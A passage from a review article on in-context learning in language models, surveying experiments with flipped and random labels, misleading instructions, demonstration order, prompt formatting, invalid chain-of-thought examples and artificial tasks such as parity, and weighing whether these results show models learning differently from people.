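| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

After eight flipped demonstrations, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the flipped label about 63 per cent of the time, so a few examples can partly override the ordinary meaning of the labels in a small model. Gemma-3-4B mostly kept to the ordinary meaning. In all four models, accuracy was still falling at eight demonstrations, and Jerry Wei and colleagues used four times as many in two-class tasks. Krishna Kumar's prompts also began with an instruction to classify each review as POS or NEG, which contradicts the flipped examples. A model that kept to the ordinary meaning may have been following that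 instruction, and a person given the same prompt would face the same conflict.

### Task recognition and task learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated task recognition from task learning, the two possibilities behind these disputes. They define pure recognition, in which the model picks out a familiar task without using the pairs, by an equation:

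$$p\big(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big) = p\big(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\big)$$

The left side is the model's prediction given the demonstrations as input-label pairs. The right side is its prediction given the same inputs and labels, but no information about which label belongs to which input. If the two sides are equal, the pairing makes no difference to the prediction. For example, a list of restaurant comments and the words "positive" and "negative" may be enough to identify the task, regardless of which word follows which comment.

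Pan and colleagues used random labels to measure recognition and invented labels, such as numbers and letters, to measure learning. They reassigned the invented labels for every prompt because even a digit can carry an association. For instance, models tended to link "0" with negative opinions. They tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 classification datasets.

With random labels, performance stayed roughly the same with larger models and more demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, was about 10 points better than guessing after eight demonstrations. With invented labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, but large ones improved steadily. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with invented labels as with the correct ones. Improvement was slower on harder tasks, such as deciding whether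 one sentence follows from another.

These results explain much of the disagreement over random labels. Random labels reduce small models' performance only slightly because these models rely mostly on recognising the task. Large models also use the pairing of inputs with labels, so their performance falls more. However, random labels measure recognition alone only if the misleading pairs don't reduce performance, and Kossen and colleagues found that they usually do. A large model's score with random labels may therefore understate how well it recognises the task.

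Invented labels can also require very little learning. If a model already distinguishes complaints from praise, a single correct demonstration could show which one "bar" stands for. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning may partly be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps patterns in the prompt to concepts from pretraining.

Kossen and colleagues designed a harder test using private messages that two of them had written to each other. The model had to identify who wrote each message. Pretraining may have given it a general idea of authorship, but because the messages were private, it could not have learned how these two write to each other. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and performance improved with more demonstrations. This is strong evidence that models can learn a new link between inputs and labels from a prompt. But it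 doesn't show how they do it, because a model could form a description of each writer's style or simply copy the label of the most similar messages.

Recognition and learning may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed both abilities during pretraining and found that they compete, and that the model's in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger.

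### Eight identical labels

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave every demonstration the same label, whereas random and flipped labels keep both classes in the prompt. In the main task, a model reads a short description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", and answers "dog" or "cat". Liu labelled all eight demonstrations "cat", then gave the model a query whose right answer was "dog". Accuracy was 12 per cent or less in all six models tested (0.8 to 8 billion weights), and 0 or 1 per cent in five of them.

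Liu scored only the queries whose right answer was missing from the demonstrations. A model that always repeats "cat" gets 0 per cent on these, but would get 50 per cent on an even mixture of cats and dogs. Some of the models were also weak even when the demonstrations had equal numbers of both labels, with accuracy ranging from 51 to 86 per cent. The clearest case is Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy fell from 86 per cent with balanced labels to 42 per cent with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", and to 0 with identical labels.

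The effect also appeared with four possible answers, "dog", "cat", "bird" and "fish". Three models scored 78 to 92 per cent with balanced labels, 45 to 73 with random labels and 0 with identical ones. Random labels, unlike identical ones, still show the model which answers are possible, so the finding is compatible with the 2022 result that the set of labels matters more than their correctness.

Liu then replaced the labels with a mixture of the nonsense tokens "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". Four models gave these tokens 42 to 67 per cent of the total probability, and gave "dog" less than 0.2 per cent. Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the demonstrations as a complete list of permitted answers, and argues that this conflicts with latent-concept Bayesian inference, the theory that a model uses demonstrations to infer which familiar task it faces. But the low probability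 for "dog" is unsurprising, because anyone who sees only "foo", "vex" and similar words in the answer position has good reason to reply with one of them.

The four-animal task is a better test of the "complete list" idea because its labels are ordinary words. In one condition, the demonstrations used "cat", "bird" and "fish" but never "dog". Leaving "dog" out made it less likely but did not exclude it. When "dog" was the right answer, Pythia-1B gave it a probability of only 0.035, but Llama-3.2-1B gave it 0.345 and Qwen3-8B 0.409. The last two models chose "dog" on nearly half of these queries.

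It is also unclear whether people would behave differently. Someone who sees eight items all labeled "cat" might decide that the answer is always "cat", or might ignore the pattern and go by the description. Liu accepts that identical labels are strong evidence for a task with a constant answer, and reports no test of people on the same prompts. Without that comparison, the sharp drop in accuracy shows a practical weakness of these models, but not a difference from human learning. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt format. Two instruction-tuned models showed gaps of 52 to 87 points with plain prompts, but a chat format cut the gap to 18 points in one model and reversed it in the other.

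### Was the right answer there and then overridden?

Liu also studied the internals of two models. For Llama-3.2-1B, Liu used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an earlier layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. The scores roughly show which answer the model favours at each layer. At layers 9 to 11 of 16, "dog" scored higher than "cat" on almost every query, even when all the demonstrations were labelled "cat". By layer 14, "dog" scored higher on none of them. Liu interprets this as the model working out the right answer in its middle layers and later layers overriding it.

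The evidence for this interpretation is incomplete. With balanced labels, the logit lens's accuracy also fell in the upper layers, from about 100 to 49 per cent, so identical labels don't explain some of the decline. A more serious problem is that "dog" was the right answer to every scored query. If the middle layers favoured "dog" whatever the description, the logit lens would show the same near-perfect accuracy. Liu reversed the roles of "cat" and "dog" to check the models' final answers, and doing the same at each layer would help to show whether the middle layers distinguish the two animals.

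Liu used activation patching to find which parts of the model cause the effect. In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the output of the attention heads at the final position in layers 7, 10 and 11 with their output from a run on the same query with balanced labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 in the balanced run. On average, the patch restored 98.4 per cent of the difference. Liu tried all 560 possible sets of three layers, and this set ranked second. The average set restored 18 per cent. In Llama-3.2-1B, it took five layers to restore 89 per cent.

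Patching shows that the labels affect the answer largely through attention in a few layers. It does not show that Pythia-1B had already computed the right answer, because the restored information came from a different run whose demonstrations included both labels. The individual heads Liu identified are not indispensable, since setting the output of two leading heads to zero did not remove the effect. Doing so also made the model worse on balanced prompts, which suggests that these heads promote labels in general.

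### Which human parallels survive

The label experiments refute the claim that a model always learns the rule from the pairs in its prompt. Small models still do better than guessing when the labels are random, and Gemma-3-4B still gives the ordinary answer four times out of five after eight flipped examples. The private messages are equally strong evidence against the opposite claim, that demonstrations can only activate a task the model already knows.

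A weaker parallel still holds, which is that models, like people, combine new examples with what they already know. People also have strong expectations about the word "positive" and might need many examples before using it for complaints. To find out whether the similarity goes further, researchers would have to give people the same flipped labels and compare how quickly people and models change their answers. Even if the rates matched, the model might be copying labels, as in the circuit Gao and Gao describe, while people apply a rule.

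## Experiments that change the instructions, order and reasoning steps

A person given a written task relies on the instruction and on the steps of any worked example, but the order of the examples and the punctuation between them should matter little. Researchers have altered all of these in prompts. Models often did well with instructions and reasoning steps that made no sense, and often did badly after changes to order or punctuation that didn't affect the meaning. Both results look unlike human behaviour, but few of the researchers tested people on the same material.

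### Instructions for the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tested models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates, most of which put text between the two sentences. The table shows four kinds of template, applied to the sentences "The kitchen had closed, so we left hungry" and "We ate at the restaurant".

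| Template | Text between the sentences | Answer if the model does as told |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying that | No |
| Misleading | Is that grammatically correct? | Yes |
| Irrelevant | A remark about Middle English | No instruction to follow |
| Empty | Nothing | No instruction to follow |

Webson and Pavlick reasoned that if models used instructions as people do, they should score highest with the instructive templates. But GPT-3, with 16 demonstrations in its prompt, did about equally well with the instructive, misleading and irrelevant templates. It did clearly worse only with the empty templates, so the added words had some effect, though apparently not through their meaning.

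T0++, a model fine-tuned on hundreds of written prompts, was tested without demonstrations. It scored 78 per cent both with a proper instruction and with a template containing a question about whether the second sentence was grammatical. Every sentence in the test was grammatical, so answering that question correctly would have meant answering "yes" each time and scoring only 52.7 per cent. On average, however, T0++ was the only model in the study that did better with instructive templates than with any other kind.

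Most of the study's other results come from models whose weights the researchers updated on the examples, so they provide little evidence about in-context learning. Webson and Pavlick concluded that the results cast major doubt on whether models understand instructions as people do. But this conclusion assumes that people would do badly with the same templates. Webson and Pavlick found it difficult to imagine a person scoring 72 per cent on such a subtle task when the only instruction was a complaint about Middle English inflections.

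### The same prompts given to people

Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* They gave 22 of the templates, lightly edited, to workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker answered one test question before seeing any others, so nobody could learn the task from earlier items. For the misleading templates, they chose sentences for which the stated task and the inference task had opposite answers, so they could tell which task a person was doing.

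When the instruction was an irrelevant complaint about Middle English, people scored 79 per cent on inference. Two instruction-tuned models, T0++ and Flan-T5, each scored 83 per cent, while GPT-4 scored 75 and GPT-3.5 scored 67. The researchers had picked easy sentences, so the human score is not directly comparable with the 72 per cent that had seemed implausible for a person. But people clearly can work out a sensible task from two sentences and an irrelevant remark, so a model's ability to do the same is no evidence that it is unlike them.

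When the instructions were misleading, by contrast, people usually followed them, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do inference anyway. One template was a question about whether the second sentence had the same meaning as the first. People answered that question and scored zero on inference, whereas T0++ scored 100 per cent. GPT-4 also scored 100 per cent with that template, but it mostly followed the instructions across all the misleading templates, though this varied widely between templates. Some models from 2021 to 2023 therefore differed from people in this respect, but the strongest model tested differed less.

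Only the result for misleading instructions is evidence that models differ from people, but without the human control both findings would have counted as such evidence. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) also shows why controls matter. An earlier study had found that people did well on a set of tricky comprehension questions, but the new experiment reproduced this result only when people could look back at the text. When they could not, their accuracy fell below that of GPT-4 and Falcon-180B-chat.

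In a small pilot, Webson and colleagues gave students 32 questions in a row under a single instruction. Eight of the students also learned after each question whether their answer was correct for an inference task, whatever the instruction said. A student told to identify paraphrases soon worked out the real task. Of two students told to judge grammar, one eventually worked it out and the other remained confused. Eight people are too few for firm conclusions, but the pilot suggests that people also abandon an instruction when demonstrations contradict it.

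### Definitions against demonstrations

Researchers who classify political texts write codebooks, which define each category and give it a label. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, attached every definition in a codebook to a different label. For example, the definition of a march might appear under the label "rally". A model that follows the codebook should then label a march "rally" instead of "march", the label it should choose if it relies on the usual meaning of the words.

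Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, rarely followed the codebook. On news reports about protests in the United States, it gave the label with the matching definition 11 per cent of the time and the original label 56 per cent. On sentences from party platforms, which had 49 possible labels, the figures were 3 and 30 per cent. Most of its other answers matched neither. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, followed the new definitions for 24.5 per cent of the protest reports in a smaller test and for none of the platform sentences. Fine-tuning on texts labelled by people made two smaller models reproduce the original labels more often, but did not reliably make them follow the new definitions.

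Demonstrations were much more effective. Mishra and colleagues retrieved labelled texts similar to the query and added them to the prompt. When the definitions had been assigned to new labels but the demonstrations kept the old ones, Mistral-7B's average score against the new codebook was at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers relabelled the same demonstrations to match the new definitions, the average rose to between 0.485 and 0.704, depending on the dataset.

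The researchers also tried a simple rule that uses no language model and picks the most common label among the retrieved texts. On the two datasets where demonstrations helped Mistral-7B most, this rule achieved 74 to 93 per cent of the same improvement. Most of the gain could therefore come from copying the labels of similar texts rather than learning the categories from the examples. Copying labels is one of the candidate procedures for the restaurant prompt.

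Conflicts between instructions and examples also affect models outside political science. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) reports that Camassa and Shiller found models that stopped following an instruction and followed the pattern in the demonstrations after seeing enough contradictory examples. Standard ability tests did not predict well which models would switch, according to the same report. The students in the pilot did something similar to the models that switched. Mishra and colleagues' main experiments had no human comparison, and it is not obvious what people would do. A trained coder would probably follow a strange codebook, but might also report it as a misprint.

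### The order of the demonstrations

Someone who can see four examples at once has the same evidence whichever comes first. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested models with all 24 possible orders of four examples when classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The same models were more than 85 per cent accurate with some orders and close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing with others. In most of the low-accuracy cases, the model gave one label far too often.

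An order of examples that worked well for one model did not reliably work well for another. One order gave 88.7 per cent accuracy with the largest version of GPT-2 and 51.6 per cent with the next largest. The rankings of the 24 orders for two sizes of GPT-3 had almost no correlation (0.05). If some orders simply made the task clearer, as a good teacher's choice of order might, one would expect them to help most models. The largest GPT-3's accuracy varied much less between orders on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but the standard deviation was still 7.3 points on a task of separating subjective from objective sentences.

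Newer models vary less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models on topic classification, multiple-choice questions and mathematics. They chose $M = 10$ sets of demonstrations, put each set in $P = 10$ random orders, and averaged the standard deviation within each set:

$$\bar{\sigma} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \operatorname{std}(a_{i,1}, \ldots, a_{i,P})$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the accuracy with set $i$ in order $j$. The result ranged from about 1.2 to 3.6 points across models and averaged 2.0. Using entirely different demonstrations had only a slightly larger effect, averaging 2.3 points. The abstract mentions GPT-5, but the experiments used only its smallest version, GPT-5-nano, whose result was 2.3 points. The accuracy of larger models generally varied less, though not in every model family.

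With dozens of demonstrations, the effect of their order depends on the task. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, found that order mattered less as they added examples to classification prompts, but more as they added worked solutions to reasoning prompts. They interpret the reasoning result as a sign of real learning, because students also depend on the sequence of lessons. They then used a numerical measure of similarity in meaning to arrange the demonstrations so that the content changed gradually from one to the next. This raised accuracy by up to 5.4 points on a mathematics task with 64 demonstrations.

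The gain is real, but sensitivity to order is weak evidence that models learn as students do. Lu and colleagues observed it in models that failed the task outright. Kossen and colleagues found that models favour whichever labelling rule came last, which could make order matter even if the models accumulate no understanding. Chung and colleagues did not test whether people also learn better from the sequences that suited the models.

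### Format, punctuation and the scoring of answers

The largest swings come from changes that carry no meaning at all. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied capital letters, spacing and the symbols between parts of a prompt, while keeping the words, the demonstrations and their order fixed. They measured the gap between the best and worst format for each task:

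$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i) - \min_i m(p_i)$$

Here $m(p_i)$ is the model's accuracy with format $p_i$. Across 53 tasks and several open models, the median spread was 7.5 points with only ten formats per task. The largest spread was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 in a search over 320 formats. More demonstrations, larger models and instruction tuning did not remove the effect.

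In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character between demonstrations, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18 to 29 points for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 78.6 per cent with "@" between demonstrations and 33.0 per cent with "?".

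The spread depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so it can exaggerate how unstable a model usually is. GPT-4o averaged 69.3 per cent over all 30 characters, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so most characters gave scores well above the worst one. The open models also became steadier when the prompt stated which character separated the examples, as one would expect if part of the difficulty was telling where one example ended and the next began. A stray question mark might confuse a person too, but it seems less likely to lower their score by 46 points.

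Some of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scoring rules with a second language model that judged whether each answer was right. For a set of science questions, the usual automatic rule compared the probabilities of the answer options. Across 12 wordings of those questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy was 28 points under this rule but only 0.5 points with the model judge. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17, or 17 points, for the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and may be a misprint for 0.017.) Sclar and colleagues' main results also used a rule that compares option probabilities.

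However, individual answers can vary even when the average is stable. Hua and colleagues had human annotators check a sample of the answers. In 73 per cent of the questions, either all 12 wordings led to a correct answer or none did, while in the other 27 per cent, whether the model was right depended on the wording. The experiment also varied the wording of questions rather than the characters between demonstrations, so it doesn't show how much of GPT-4o's drop came from scoring.

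According to reviews from 2026, instruction tuning has not removed the problem. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that later models need carefully written examples less but can still be sensitive to phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models consistently do worse when valid instructions use wording that was not in their training data. This suggests that the familiarity of an instruction's wording matters as well as its meaning. People also find familiar phrasing easier, so the size of the effect is more informative than its existence, but none of these format studies measured the effect in people.

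### Worked examples with bad reasoning

Chain-of-thought demonstrations show the steps to an answer, so a model that learns to reason from them should do badly when the steps are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the steps by hand to make them invalid. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version calculates that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, which has no basis in the problem, to reach the same answer of 39.

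The table gives the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on 800 of the school maths problems in GSM8K after different demonstrations.

| Steps in the demonstrations | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Valid | 48.5 |
| Invalid | 39.5 |
| Numbers and wording out of order | 23.1 |
| None, only the answer | 15.4 |
| Numbers and wording unrelated to the question | 11.0 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that invalid steps preserved more than 80 per cent of the performance. Since the model could already solve 15.4 per cent of the problems without any steps, a fairer measure is the share of the improvement that invalid steps preserved, which is 73 per cent. Valid logic did help. Of the 196 problems that the model solved after only one of the two kinds of demonstration, it solved 134 after valid steps and 62 after invalid ones. But relevance and order mattered much more, and the model did worse with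 unrelated steps than with none.

The model did not imitate the bad logic. When its final answer was right, its steps were almost always valid. Wang and colleagues infer that the model learned most of its reasoning ability in pretraining, and that the demonstrations mostly showed it what kind of text to produce. In this respect the result resembles the 2022 finding that random labels often did little harm.

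In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on 23 harder tasks with Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code. One of their invalid demonstrations simplifies "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives. On average, Codex did almost as well with invalid steps as with valid ones, and better than with answers alone, though the ranking varied by task. The researchers also found mistakes in the demonstrations that earlier researchers had used as correct, such as giving −61 times −3 as 123.

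The logic in the demonstrations seems to matter even less with stronger models. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports that invalid steps in the demonstrations barely changed the accuracy of ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-4 still solved 89.5 per cent of the GSM8K problems.

These experiments weaken the claim that models learn from the worked examples how to reason. They do not show that models differ from people, because an adult who knows arithmetic could also read the nonsense about Leah's chocolates, recognise the kind of problem and solve the next one correctly. A fairer comparison would give people and models worked examples, with and without errors, of a method new to both.

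### What the model's own reasoning text does

Altering the demonstrations does not show whether a model uses the steps it writes itself. In a 2025 position paper, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues argued that researchers should stop treating these steps as a record of thinking. The steps may help a model reach an answer even if the model does not use them as a reader would interpret them. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same group, supports this argument with an experiment. The researchers trained transformers to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search algorithm. Models trained on steps from other mazes solved about as many problems as models trained on the right steps, and sometimes more. However, these models learned only mazes, and did so through changes to their weights, so the result may not apply to a general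 language model that follows a prompt.

*On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) argues that it is misleading to call a base model's invalid inferences reasoning errors, because the model was not trained to make valid ones. A base model has had only pretraining, which rewards likely text whether or not it is logical. Suppose the prompt states that if Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner, and that Sam made dinner. A base model would continue with "Ann had lunch", which does not follow. According to the paper, the same circuits produce this continuation and the valid ones.

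People often make the same mistake about Ann and Sam, so the answer alone does not distinguish people from the model. The argument depends on what pretraining rewards, so it is weaker for models with further training. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, developers typically let a model write at length and reward it when its final answer is correct. The text before the answer could then become more useful to the model, which could come to depend on it more. But this reward favours any text that leads to correct answers, even if a reader would find its logic poor.

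Chung and colleagues provide some evidence that reasoning models do depend on this text. They gave two Qwen3 models 128 worked solutions and measured their accuracy with and without the "thinking" mode, in which the model writes extended reasoning before its reply. Switching it off lowered the larger model's accuracy from 73.1 to 65.8 per cent on geometry and from 91.3 to 88.2 per cent on number theory, but made no difference on questions about detective stories. The smaller model's accuracy fell by between 2.6 and 4.8 percentage points on the three tasks. Reasoning models also improved fairly steadily as the number of worked solutions grew, while the accuracy of ordinary models fluctuated and sometimes fell.

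These results show that writing out reasoning steps helps, but they do not show that the meaning of the steps contributes. Switching off the thinking mode removes both the content of the steps and the extra computation the model performs as it writes each token. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to change a step in the model's own text, such as an intermediate sum, and check whether the answer changes to match.

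*From Harm to Help* (2025) describes reasoning models copying steps from a demonstration that shares vocabulary with the query but needs a different method. In its example, a demonstration splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18, and the model then does the same in a problem about divisibility by 22. However, if the problem uses each digit exactly once, the copied step is appropriate, because divisibility by 11 requires two sums of 18. In that case, the model omits only the requirement that the last digit be even.

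Chung and colleagues' averages are better evidence. Demonstrations whose questions most resembled the query led to lower accuracy than the least similar ones on mathematics and detective stories, but to higher accuracy on sorting bank customers' requests. Copying from a similar example works when similar questions have the same label, but two geometry problems can look alike and need different methods. Students who have just practised one method make the same kind of mistake, using it on problems that need another.

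## Tests on artificial tasks and shifted cases

Most of the experiments described so far used familiar material such as film reviews and school mathematics, so a model could often answer from what it had learned in pretraining. Artificial tasks remove much of that help by using material with no ordinary meaning, such as the string 0100110. Experimenters also write the program that generates the strings, so they can control how far the test cases differ from the demonstrations. This difference is called a distribution shift. It helps show whether a model has found the rule, which also holds for unusual cases, or a shortcut that may work only for cases like those in the prompt.

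### Parity worked by hand

In one common artificial task, parity, the label is 1 if a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 0s, and 0 if it contains an odd number. A solver can read the string from left to right and remember only whether the count of 0s so far is odd or even. For 0100110, the steps are:

| Symbol read | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of 0s so far | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | odd | even |

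The string has four 0s, an even number, so its label is 1. If the last symbol were 1, the string would have three 0s and the label would be 0. Changing any other single symbol would also reverse the label. The demonstration most similar to a new string may well have the opposite label, so parity is hard for a learner that copies the label of the most similar demonstration, which was one of the candidate procedures for the restaurant prompt.

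### A strict definition of learning

Parity is one of nine tasks that de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, used to test whether in-context learning deserves its name. The paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. De Wynter's definition adapts probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A learner $f$ sees labelled examples from a distribution $P$, which determines how often each kind of input occurs. It then faces a test set $E$ from a distribution $Q$. It has learned the task if, for every $Q$,

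$$\Pr\big[\operatorname{error}(f, E) \le \epsilon\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here the error is the proportion of wrong answers, $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable error, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the learner must have at least a 95 per cent chance of getting 90 per cent or more of a test set right.

PAC learning doesn't restrict how a learner works, so a frozen model with demonstrations in its prompt can count as $f$. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, and uses experiments to test how well it works. In standard PAC learning, the test items come from the same distribution as the examples, but de Wynter's condition also requires the learner to succeed on distributions it has never seen.

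De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE with 0 to 100 demonstrations. Some prompts contained only demonstrations. Others added a description of the task, the program that generated the strings, instructions that a model had rewritten to improve its own score, or a chain of thought. Each task had five test sets, one from the same distribution as the demonstrations and four at increasing distances from it. De Wynter also gave 5 per cent of the items the wrong label to guard against memorised answers, so a model that applied the rule perfectly would be expected to score only 95 per cent.

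For each task, the table shows the best average across models, the best score by a single model, and the best score by a simple classifier. The classifiers were decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and small neural networks. Three of the averages leave out models that ran out of room in the prompt.

| Task | Best average (%) | Best model (%) | Simple classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the pattern "abcabb" in a string | 94 | 96 | 87 |
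| Check that a path visits every point of a network once | 89 | 93 | not tested |
| Check a vending machine's final balance | 81 | 94 | 84 |
| Parity | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Check the missing part of a route through a maze | 77 | 83 | not tested |
| Check the result of adding and removing items on a stack | 73 | 92 | 72 |
| Check a whole route through a maze | 63 | 70 | not tested |
| Check that one string is another reversed | 61 | 77 | 72 |
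| Calculate a vending machine's final balance | 16 | 20 | not tested |

Seven of the nine best averages came from prompts with 50 or 100 demonstrations. Models scored 94 per cent on pattern matching but 63 per cent on maze solving, even though in formal language theory both tasks need only a machine with a fixed number of internal states, like the odd-or-even tracker for parity. De Wynter takes such gaps as a sign that models lack a general method for tasks of this kind. But the mazes were more than 400 characters long and an ordinary pattern-matching string was about 40, so a person would probably find the mazes harder too.

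De Wynter also reports that simple classifiers beat the models' average performance in half of the tasks. The published table gives classifier scores for five tasks, and the classifiers are ahead in three. The best single model beat the classifier on all of these tasks except parity. The classifiers trained on 2,000 examples, while the models had at most 100 in their prompts. The comparison shows that simple classifiers can learn these tasks from examples, but not that they learn more from each example than the models do.

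### Nonsense instructions

Most of the prompts stated the rule, so high scores in the table do not necessarily show that a model learned it from the demonstrations. The parity description, for instance, states that an even number of 0s means the label 1. Eight of the nine best averages came from prompts with an instruction of this kind.

De Wynter's nonsense prompts are a better test of learning from examples. They replaced the instruction with sentences like "Every zumpus is a shumpus" and kept the correct demonstrations. Accuracy was low at first, sometimes zero, but rose quickly as demonstrations were added. On parity, the best average with nonsense instructions was 80 per cent, the same as with any other prompt. It was 92 per cent on pattern matching, 78 on checking the vending machine and 74 on completing the maze, each within three points of the best result for that task. The models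 must have obtained their information about the tasks from the demonstrations, since the instructions contained none.

Nonsense instructions did not catch up on every task. Their best averages were 51 per cent on reversal and 54 per cent on maze solving, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On the network task, their best average was 68 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the best prompt. Even where models succeeded, their accuracy doesn't show what procedure they used, because generated strings can have regularities besides the intended rule. De Wynter suspects that models rely on these regularities.

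De Wynter explains the fading effect of the instruction with a formula. Let $Y$ be the event that the model answers correctly, $p$ the instruction and $D_1, \ldots, D_k$ the demonstrations. Leaving out a term for the query, the probability is

$$\Pr[Y \mid p, D_1, \ldots, D_k] \propto \Pr[Y]\,\Pr[p \mid Y]\prod_{i=1}^{k}\Pr[D_i \mid Y]$$

The instruction contributes one factor and each demonstration contributes another, so the instruction matters less as $k$ grows. This assumes that the demonstrations are independent once $Y$ is fixed, but a transformer's computation need not satisfy that assumption. The instruction's declining influence is also poor evidence that models differ from people, because people too worked around irrelevant instructions in Webson and colleagues' experiment.

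Accuracy was far lower when de Wynter also replaced the words in the reasoning steps of the worked solutions with random ones. It averaged 23 per cent, mainly because many replies had no readable answer. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4 Turbo's 76 per cent on the stack task with 50 demonstrations.

### How much a shift hurts

Accuracy usually fell as the test cases moved away from the demonstrations, but only by about 0.6 points on average from one test set to the next. It fell most with chain-of-thought prompts, by 1.4 points per step, compared with 0.4 or 0.5 for the other meaningful prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy with chain-of-thought prompts fell by 2.7 points per step, or about 11 points over the whole range. De Wynter concludes that models learn the distribution they have seen more than the rule behind it, and that in-context learning is therefore not a robust form of learning.

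The shift also made inputs longer in most tasks, which complicates this conclusion. In the pattern-matching task, the average string grew from 40 characters to 179. The worked solution uses at least 15 words per character, so a 179-character string would need more than 2,600 words. De Wynter limited chain-of-thought replies to 1,024 tokens and counted unreadable answers as wrong. A model that imitated the worked solution would therefore have run out of tokens on many of the shifted strings. When de Wynter excluded unreadable answers, the special sensitivity of chain-of-thought prompts to the shift became hard to see.

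The procedure in the printed solution is also flawed. When a letter doesn't fit the pattern, it clears its tally without checking whether that letter could begin a new match. In "aabcabb", it would discard the second "a" and miss the pattern, so a model that learned these steps perfectly would still get some answers wrong.

It is also unclear whether the weakness is specific to in-context learning. De Wynter's simple classifiers also did worse on shifted cases, except on parity. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) directly compared in-context learning with fine-tuning. They invented languages with a probabilistic grammar and gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, the same example strings either in the prompt or as training data. They then tested whether each model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than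 strings with one error. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

Fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, brought every model above 0.99, while in-context learning with up to 32 examples gave averages between 0.59 and 0.78, depending on the model family. But when Ghosh and colleagues changed the rules of the grammar, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original. This suggests that learning by changing the weights does not protect against this kind of shift. The shift differs from de Wynter's, in which the rule stays the same and only the inputs change. Here the rule itself changes, and a learner that had mastered the original grammar perfectly would have no reason to accept strings that break it.

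Ghosh and colleagues also found that in-context learning depended on the symbols used to write the language. With the same grammar, Qwen-2.5-7B did worst when the symbols were tokens that were rare in its pretraining data. The choice of symbols affected fine-tuning much less. A learner that used only abstract structure would do equally well with any symbols, so artificial languages reduce the influence of pretraining but don't remove it.

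### When the demonstrations fit two rules

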